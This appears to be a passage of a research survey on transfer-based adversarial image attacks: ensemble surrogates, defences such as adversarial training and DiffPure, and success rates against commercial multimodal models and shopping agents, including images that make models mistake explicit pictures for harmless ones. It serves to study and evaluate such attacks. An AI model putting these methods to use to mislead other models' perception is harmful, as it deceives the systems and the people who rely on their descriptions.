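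The paper's own method has four surrogates but uses only three in each iteration, changing the selection as it goes. It also reached 45.2 per cent, using 13.3 gigabytes and taking 4.6 minutes. With two surrogates per iteration, it reached 44.4 per cent in 3.1 minutes. An attack can therefore benefit from a surrogate without using it in every iteration, much as a model can be trained on a few examples at a time.

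### Gradient conflict

According to Chuan Liu and colleagues, extra models help only if the attack can reconcile their gradients. They attacked between 1 and 30 surrogates and measured the size of the combined gradient after ten iterations. As they added surrogates, it shrank toward zero with plain averaging and momentum but grew with CWA, which goes through the surrogates one by one. They call the way the gradients cancel each other "gradient conflict" and conclude that it eventually stops the plain attack from making progress. They used CWA for the scaling experiments, so the logarithmic law describes CWA, not ensemble attacks in general.

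A shrinking gradient is not enough to show that an attack has stalled, because the sign step ignores the gradient's size and the cross-entropy gradient also shrinks when an attack succeeds. CWA defines its gradient as the total movement over all the surrogates, so it tends to grow with the number of surrogates. Comparing success rates would therefore give stronger evidence than the size of the gradient does.

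Cancellation can even help if it removes the part of each gradient that is specific to one surrogate. In the earlier example, this part is seven times as long as the part the surrogates share. The table extends that example to larger ensembles and gives the cosine between the average gradient and the shared direction.

| Surrogates | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
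| Cosine | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

Each doubling from 4 to 64 surrogates adds between 0.10 and 0.13 to the cosine, which is close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and the curve flattens after that. The example uses a cosine rather than a success rate, and its factor of seven is invented, but it shows that plain averaging over shared and private features could by itself produce something like the logarithmic law. Conflict between surrogates does harm only if fooling them requires opposite changes to the features that matter for the victim.

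Other results also suggest that plain averaging doesn't stop improving after only a few models. Yao and colleagues used it with momentum, and their success rates kept rising up to 18 models, though the networks were small. In their tests with three ImageNet surrogates, SVRE, which corrects each surrogate's gradient toward the average, gave no clear benefit. It beat plain averaging on only one of the five victims that were not surrogates, and it fooled the vision transformer ViT 32.4 per cent of the time, compared with 37.3 per cent for plain averaging.

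In the 2026 benchmark, CWA trailed the equal average with four surrogates. This doesn't refute Chuan Liu and colleagues, who say that conflict gets worse as the ensemble grows and may therefore matter little with four models. The benchmark's main comparison also used untargeted attacks, ten iterations and only convolutional surrogates, while their scaling study used targeted attacks, 40 iterations, frequency changes and a much more varied pool. Four of the scaling study's five authors also helped develop CWA, so an independent test with dozens of surrogates would be stronger evidence.

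### Perturbations that look like the target

As the ensemble grew, the perturbations looked more like the target class. Chuan Liu and colleagues also made images with all 64 classifiers and a perturbation limit of 64, a quarter of the full brightness range. These images show fur when the target class is cats, tyres for cars, cargo for ships, antlers for deer and feathers for birds.

The account based on shared features would predict this, since most accurate classifiers should recognise antlers. The evidence is pictures that the team judged by eye, without a test on people. At a limit of 64, the perturbation is also large enough to draw the object, and Chuan Liu and colleagues say the attack then turns into image generation.

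### A guarantee in place of more models

However many surrogates an attacker adds, an image may still fail on a particular victim. Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, tried to replace the hope of transfer with a proof. Their attack uses one surrogate at a time and trains it to imitate the victim around a single photograph:

1. The attacker draws 10,000 other images, picks the 299 closest to the photograph, and asks the victim to label them. Together with the photograph, these are the training set.
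2. The attacker trains a ResNet-18 on the set and makes an adversarial image for it with a short momentum attack.
3. The attacker submits the image to the victim. If the victim gives the same wrong label as the surrogate, the attack is over.
4. Otherwise the image joins the training set with the victim's label, the attacker narrows the search to a smaller region around it, and the process returns to the second step.

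The proof relies on the shrinking region. Let $\varepsilon$ be a margin of confidence that the surrogate always has on its training images, and let $\gamma$ be the most its outputs can change per unit change in the pixels. The surrogate must then give a training image and any image closer to it than $\varepsilon/\gamma$ the same label. The distance between successive images is at most $t^{\,j-1}r$ in round $j$, where $r$ is the starting radius and $t$ is slightly below 1, so it eventually drops below $\varepsilon/\gamma$.

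At that point the surrogate gives the new image the same label that both it and the victim gave the previous image. That label is wrong, because the new image fools the surrogate, so the previous image had already fooled the victim.

The argument depends mainly on the assumption that the attack on the surrogate succeeds in every round. If the victim classified every image in the starting region correctly, there would be no adversarial image to find. The surrogate would learn the correct labels, and the attack on it would eventually fail. Chistyakova and Pautov prove that the attack can't keep fooling good imitations of the victim forever without fooling the victim too. They consider the assumption checkable in practice and list weakening it as future work.

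The guarantee also probably takes effect too late to explain the reported results. The experiments used a starting radius of 0.125 on the 0 to 1 scale and $t = 0.99$. If a change of one brightness level near a training image can still fool the surrogate, as it can with many ImageNet classifiers, then $\varepsilon/\gamma$ is below 1/255 and the proof requires about 345 rounds. The ImageNet budget was 500 queries, and the initial training set used 300 of them, leaving 200.

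The attack fooled ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B on all 100 photographs, using an average of 488 and 489 queries respectively. Most of the rival methods that also used only the victim's labels had a 100 per cent success rate too, so the attack's advantage was its smaller perturbations. The maximum change averaged 0.153 for ResNet-50 and 0.165 for ViT-B, compared with 0.180 and 0.190 for the best rival. The attack's averages are larger than its stated starting radius of 0.125, possibly because it adds random noise to its starting points. They equal 39 and 42 on the 0 to 255 scale, more than twice the usual limit for transfer attacks.

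Cai and colleagues needed only about three queries per image for targeted attacks, but they started with about 20 trained ImageNet classifiers and usually had access to the victim model's scores. Chistyakova and Pautov's attack needs no ready-made surrogate and can work from labels alone, but it takes hundreds of queries and trains a new network every round.

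## 2017 to 2026: defended classifiers and commercial multimodal models

Most experiments on ensemble attacks test adversarial images on ordinary ImageNet classifiers. Researchers have also tested them on classifiers built to resist such attacks, and on commercial multimodal models, which take a picture and a question and reply in words. Targeted images rarely work on the better-defended classifiers, but they have often changed commercial models' descriptions of the picture.

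### Adversarial training

In its standard form, adversarial training uses the most damaging version of each training image that an attack can find inside the norm ball. If $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, the training problem is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x' \in \mathcal{B}_\epsilon(x)} L(x', y;\, \theta)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is an untargeted attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the images it produces. This training makes the network less accurate on clean photographs, probably because the network can no longer rely on fragile patterns that help to classify them. *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021) measured the drop in accuracy for ResNet-50 on the ImageNet validation images. Accuracy was 76.2 per cent after ordinary training, but 73.7 and 72.1 per cent after training against maximum-norm limits of only 0.5 and 1, on the 0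 to 255 scale.

Early versions of adversarial training made the training images with a single step along the network's own gradient. A network can learn to resist these images by making its gradient misleading, but images made on another network may still fool it. Ensemble adversarial training, which Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues introduced in 2017, adds images made on other networks. The weights of those networks stay fixed, so training can't make their gradients misleading.

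In the 2017 contest, Huang tested untargeted images with a limit of 16 on two networks trained this way, neither of which had served as a surrogate. Kurakin and colleagues report that a fair number of these images still fooled the networks, but Huang's targeted images did not transfer well.

### A defence against public surrogates only

A classifier that only has to resist transferred images does not need full robustness. *PubDef* (2023) trains a classifier on images made with a few public models, four for CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNet, using one standard attack. Its clean accuracy was at most 5 percentage points below that of the best undefended models. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy under attack was 20 points higher than that of the best earlier defence. Accuracy under attack was measured against the most successful of 264 attacks, each pairing one of 24 source models with one of 11 algorithms.

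Training on more source models (8, 12 or all 24) raised accuracy under attack by only about one point and lowered clean accuracy by about one. Attackers gain much more from extra models than this defender did. Each of the 264 attacks used a single source model, so the test did not measure how well the defence works against an ensemble.

### Cleaning the image

Some defences leave the classifier alone and try to remove the perturbation first. DiffPure uses a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to turn noisy pictures into clean ones. It mixes the submitted image $x'$ with random noise $n$,

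$$x_{\text{noisy}} = \sqrt{a}\,x' + \sqrt{1-a}\;n$$

and the generator then removes the noise. A smaller $a$ drowns more of the perturbation but also more of the photograph, and any detail that the generator reconstructs wrongly can cause a mistake. HGD, an older method, uses a network trained to remove perturbations so that the classifier responds as it would to the clean picture.

Cleaning can make a classifier much less accurate. *CAAD 2018* (2018) tested two new defences of this type. Both resisted the winning attack from the 2017 contest much better than that contest's top defences did, but one classified only 77.8 per cent of clean photographs correctly.

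A cleaned classifier may also resist transferred images without being robust, because its weaknesses can differ from those of the undefended network on which the attacker made the images. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) re-examined a defence that randomises its input. The defence had kept 36 per cent accuracy in its original evaluation, but a stronger attack aimed at the defended model reduced this to under 1 per cent.

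### Ensembles trained to disagree

A defender can also train several networks together, penalise them for sharing weaknesses, and combine their answers. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) lists several versions of this defence. TRS keeps the networks' loss gradients dissimilar, GAL shrinks the space in which adversarial images lie, and DVERGE trains the networks to share fewer vulnerabilities.

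Independent failures make a majority vote safer only if the attack usually fails on the individual members. Suppose each of three networks has a 0.3 probability of classifying an image as the attacker's target. The vote fails 30 per cent of the time if the networks always fail together, but only 21.6 per cent of the time if they fail independently, because at least two must fail. If the probability is 0.7, independence raises the vote's failure rate from 70 to 78.4 per cent.

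Disagreement may also reduce clean accuracy, because networks that must not share fragile but useful patterns have fewer of them each.

### Near zero in one study, large gains in another

The table gives success rates in per cent for four of the defended classifiers in Wang and colleagues' February 2026 benchmark, with a limit of 16. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. OPS applies random transformations and perturbations while computing the gradient.

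| Defence | Untargeted, plain attack on one surrogate | Untargeted, equal average of four | Targeted, equal average of four | Targeted, L2T | Targeted, OPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 39.7 | 43.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 45.2 |
| Randomised smoothing | 26.2 | 31.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 36.3 |
| HGD | 5.9 | 63.0 | 0.1 | 86.8 | 70.0 |
| DiffPure | 8.7 | 20.6 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 39.1 |

Untargeted attacks succeeded about 40 per cent of the time on the adversarially trained network, but mostly on images it would have misclassified anyway. Even the least successful untargeted attack in the benchmark scored 38.4 per cent, so the network probably gets nearly 38 per cent of these photographs wrong without any attack. If so, the four-surrogate ensemble added only five points, fooling about 8 per cent of the images that the network would have got right.

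The plain attack's rates also suggest roughly how much the other defences reduce ordinary accuracy. On the same photographs, the ordinary error rate seems to be up to about 26 per cent with smoothing, 9 per cent with DiffPure and 6 per cent with HGD.

Apart from OPS, no targeted attack in the benchmark scored above 0.3 per cent on the adversarially trained network or 2.9 per cent on DiffPure. The OPS figures on the two defended models are strange, because the same images reached the target only 19.7 per cent of the time on undefended VGG-16. They look more like untargeted rates, so the benchmark may have counted any wrong label as a success for OPS on those models.

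Chuan Liu and colleagues report much better results for attackers under a stricter limit of 8. Increasing the ensemble to 64 ordinary surrogates raised targeted success by more than 70 points on HGD, more than 30 on DiffPure and more than 20 on two adversarially trained models. The logarithmic trend therefore persists on at least some kinds of adversarially trained models. If these gains cover all six doublings from one surrogate to 64, each doubling added on average about 12 points on HGD, 5 on DiffPure and 3 on the adversarially trained models.

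The benchmark's best attack also defeated HGD, but the two studies tested adversarial training on different models. Chuan Liu and colleagues attacked one model trained with a 2016 method that uses adversarial images made in a single step, and another trained with ensemble adversarial training. The benchmark used a model trained with a 2020 method. The claim by Chuan Liu and colleagues that more surrogates can break "state-of-the-art defenses", including adversarial training, is therefore too broad.

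Both studies include DiffPure, so the difference in its results needs another explanation. The benchmark's ensemble had four surrogates and did not vary its inputs, while the larger study used up to 64 surrogates and varied the inputs. The larger study also used five broad targets, such as cats and ships. Perturbations from large ensembles contain recognisable fur or antlers. A generator that restores natural-looking pictures might keep such features while removing finer noise, but neither study tested this.

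The size of the gains is also hard to interpret. A rise of 20 points could be from 1 to 21 per cent or from 50 to 70, and the paper shows the starting rates only in a plot. Its introduction gives the improvement on defended models only as "over 10%".

### From a target class to a target picture

A multimodal model has no fixed list of classes. It usually uses a network called an image encoder to turn the picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a language model to write an answer from that embedding. Images made with the 64 ImageNet classifiers transferred to three open multimodal models, but less well than to other classifiers. Chuan Liu and colleagues therefore replaced the classifiers with image encoders.

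The surrogates were 12 public CLIP encoders. Instead of a class, the attacker chooses a target picture $x_{\text{tar}}$ and looks for a permitted image whose embeddings resemble those of the target:

$$\max_{x' \in \mathcal{B}_\epsilon(x)} \; \frac{1}{12}\sum_{j=1}^{12} \cos\big(f_j(x'),\, f_j(x_{\text{tar}})\big)$$

Here $f_j$ is encoder $j$. The attacker needs neither the victim's labels nor its encoder. The method relies on different encoders measuring the similarity between pictures in much the same way when they are trained on large collections of captioned pictures. The 12 encoders were far from independent, since seven were trained on the same collection, LAION-2B, and 11 were vision transformers.

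The table shows how often three commercial models mentioned the target in their descriptions, in per cent, at limits of 8 and 16.

| Target | GPT-4o, 8 | GPT-4o, 16 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 8 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 16 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 8 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 58 | 99 | 56 | 91 | 40 | 92 |
| Car | 22 | 52 | 18 | 42 | 16 | 50 |
| Ship | 57 | 91 | 41 | 79 | 35 | 82 |
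| Deer | 40 | 89 | 37 | 74 | 29 | 82 |
| Bird | 56 | 97 | 38 | 80 | 38 | 83 |

These rates are far above the 18 per cent that Yanpei Liu and colleagues reached on Clarifai in 2016. But the paper's headline claim of success above 90 per cent on GPT-4o holds for only three of the five targets. At a limit of 16, the average rates are 86 per cent for GPT-4o, 78 for Gemini and 73 for Claude. At a limit of 8, they fall to 47, 32 and 38.

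Cars were the hardest target for all nine multimodal models in this test, so the difficulty probably comes from the target or the picture chosen to represent it. Either way, a single success rate for a model means little unless the targets are reported with it.

### Scoring a description

A description can't be scored simply by matching it to a class label, so Chuan Liu and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4, to score the results. The victim model described the image, and GPT-4 judged, yes or no, whether the description mentioned the target.

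This test is generous to the attacker. If a photograph shows a dog and the victim model describes a dog beside a cat, the attack toward "cat" counts as a success. A 99 per cent success rate therefore doesn't mean that GPT-4o failed to identify the original object 99 per cent of the time.

A stricter version also counts an attack as failed if the description mentions noise, poor quality or signs of alteration. At a limit of 8, this rule lowered the success rate by about ten percentage points, so a noticeable share of the attacks counted as successes without it had produced descriptions that mentioned such flaws.

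### Multimodal models in 2026

The commercial models attacked in that study date from 2024, but later ones have the same weakness. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked ten commercial models using three CLIP encoders as surrogates. Two earlier methods, M-Attack and FOA-Attack, succeeded on average 36.2 and 44.0 per cent of the time, while the new method succeeded 77.1 per cent of the time. Its success rate was 77.2 per cent on GPT-5.4, 81.6 on Claude 4.6 and 80.9 on Gemini 3.1, compared with 29.1, 42.8 and 38.2 per cent for M-Attack.

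The earlier methods compare only the encoders' final outputs. Nie and colleagues found that the representations of pictures and captions already align in several late layers, and that some of these layers resemble a victim's encoder more closely than the final one does. Their attack uses those layers together and favours changes that work about equally well on every surrogate. It beat the best of six rival methods by 11.6 points, a much smaller improvement than the comparison with M-Attack and FOA-Attack suggests.

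More reasoning did not reliably protect the attacked models and sometimes made the attack more effective. This may be because a language model that reasons for longer still starts from the encoder's output.

In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) deliberately used an old method, plain gradient steps against several CLIP encoders. Their images misled GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2. Success rates ranged from 22 to 100 per cent in hundreds of tests on six models. The tests covered mistaken identity and explicit pictures that the models took for harmless ones.

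The team regards these rates as a lower bound because a real attacker could try several pictures and keep the one that worked. But the attack changes only how the model perceives the image. Zhang and colleagues point out that even complete control over a model's perception would not make it report a false event if it can check the news. They also note that image attacks aimed at a model's refusals transfer much less reliably than attacks that make it misperceive a picture.

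Plain gradient steps worked well here, whereas Nie and colleagues found that two more elaborate methods usually failed. The tasks may explain the difference, since turning one face into another is a smaller change than turning a photograph into an unrelated scene.

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (October 2026) includes examples from the ordinary browser versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude models. In one, all three described a panda as a dog, and in another they described a photograph of a pizza as showing elephants. The examples show that such errors can occur in the products people use, but they don't measure how often.

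### Where transfer fails

Attacks built with CLIP surrogates work best on similar encoders. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), a study of shopping agents, reports a success rate of 82 per cent on its reference CLIP encoder, compared with 52 per cent on EVA-CLIP, 45 on SigLIP and 39 on InternViT. On GPT-4o, a single surrogate gave 13 or 16 per cent, two together gave 41, and a third and fourth added two points each. The paper describes these figures as rounded and the encoder test as preliminary, but they suggest that adding more models of the same kind soon brings little benefit.

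Attacks can also fail if the altered picture is a small part of what the model sees. In *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, Seip and Hein (2026) studied agents that choose one of five products from a screenshot of a web shop. The attacker controls one product's picture and wants the agent to choose that product, which should happen about 20 per cent of the time by chance.

On Qwen3-VL, GLM-4.6V and Kimi-VL, an earlier black-box attack with a maximum-norm limit had a success rate of only 17 to 24 per cent, about the same as an unaltered picture. The team's own attack averaged 83.7 per cent in a full shopping task, but it needed the model's weights and transferred only to fine-tuned versions of the same model. Changing an agent's choice is a different goal from causing a wrong description, so these failures do not contradict the high success rates for causing wrong descriptions.

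A multimodal model can also use an adversarially trained encoder. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tested such models on untargeted images made with five encoders, at a limit of 16, and reports that its approach resisted them. Scores on a test of recognising which objects a picture contains varied with the encoder. A model with ordinary CLIP scored 87.1 per cent, and one with a robust encoder called Sim-CLIP scored 78.3. Versions that combined CLIP with AdvXL, a large adversarially trained encoder, scored 87.2 and 87.5, so their robustness did not lower the score on this test.

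### How many images it takes to fool a whole population

One image made by Nie and colleagues led six commercial models to describe the same market scene. Attack success rates for individual models don't measure this overlap. If ten models each fail on half of all attacks, the same images may fool all ten, or different images may fool different models.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, writing in October 2026, call widespread overlap a vulnerability monoculture. To measure it, they count how many different altered versions of a picture an attacker needs to fool a given share of a group of models. For $M$ models and a share $1-\delta$, their measure is

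$$\mathrm{SAR}_{1-\delta} = \frac{1}{M}\,\min\big\{\text{number of images that together fool at least } (1-\delta)M \text{ models}\big\}$$

The letters stand for systemic adversarial robustness. Suppose an attacker wants to fool 17 models in a group of 20. The measure is 0.05 if one image is enough and 0.25 if it takes five. A low value means the models share weaknesses.

Finding the minimum number of images needed to fool $\tau$ models is computationally intractable in general, so the team estimates it with repeated ensemble attacks. The attacker makes one image against all the models, sets aside those it fools, and makes a new image against the rest, repeating until $\tau$ models have been fooled. The team proved that this takes at most $1 + (\ln\tau)/\alpha$ times the minimum number of images, where $\alpha$ measures how close each attack comes to fooling as many of the remaining models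 as any permitted image could. With 17 models to fool and perfect attacks ($\alpha = 1$), the estimate is at most about 3.8 times the minimum.

The image experiments used three groups of 20 MNIST classifiers:

- **Low diversity.** The networks had the same design and training data and differed only in their random starting points. Their average accuracy was 98.0 per cent.
- **Medium diversity.** The design stayed the same, but the training images and methods varied. Average accuracy was 98.3 per cent.
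- **High diversity.** The designs varied too, and included convolutional networks. Average accuracy was 99.2 per cent.

With a maximum-norm limit of about 13 on the 0 to 255 scale, an attacker needed substantially more images to fool the most varied group than to fool either of the others. The advantage persisted at larger limits. Variety did not reduce clean accuracy here, though the convolutional networks probably account for the higher average.

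The team then trained the varied group further on 240,000 digits labelled by a single teacher model, a ResNet-18. The number of images needed to fool 85 per cent of the group fell substantially, but attacks on individual models succeeded about as often as before, so testing each model separately would have missed the change.

The team attributes the change to the shared teacher, but the models also trained on the same 240,000 pictures. The teacher was 99.5 per cent accurate on MNIST, so its labels were probably close to the correct ones, and training on the same pictures with the correct labels might have had much the same effect. The attacks also used every model's weights, so the experiment measures how far small digit classifiers share weaknesses, but not how easily an outsider could find weaknesses that commercial models share.
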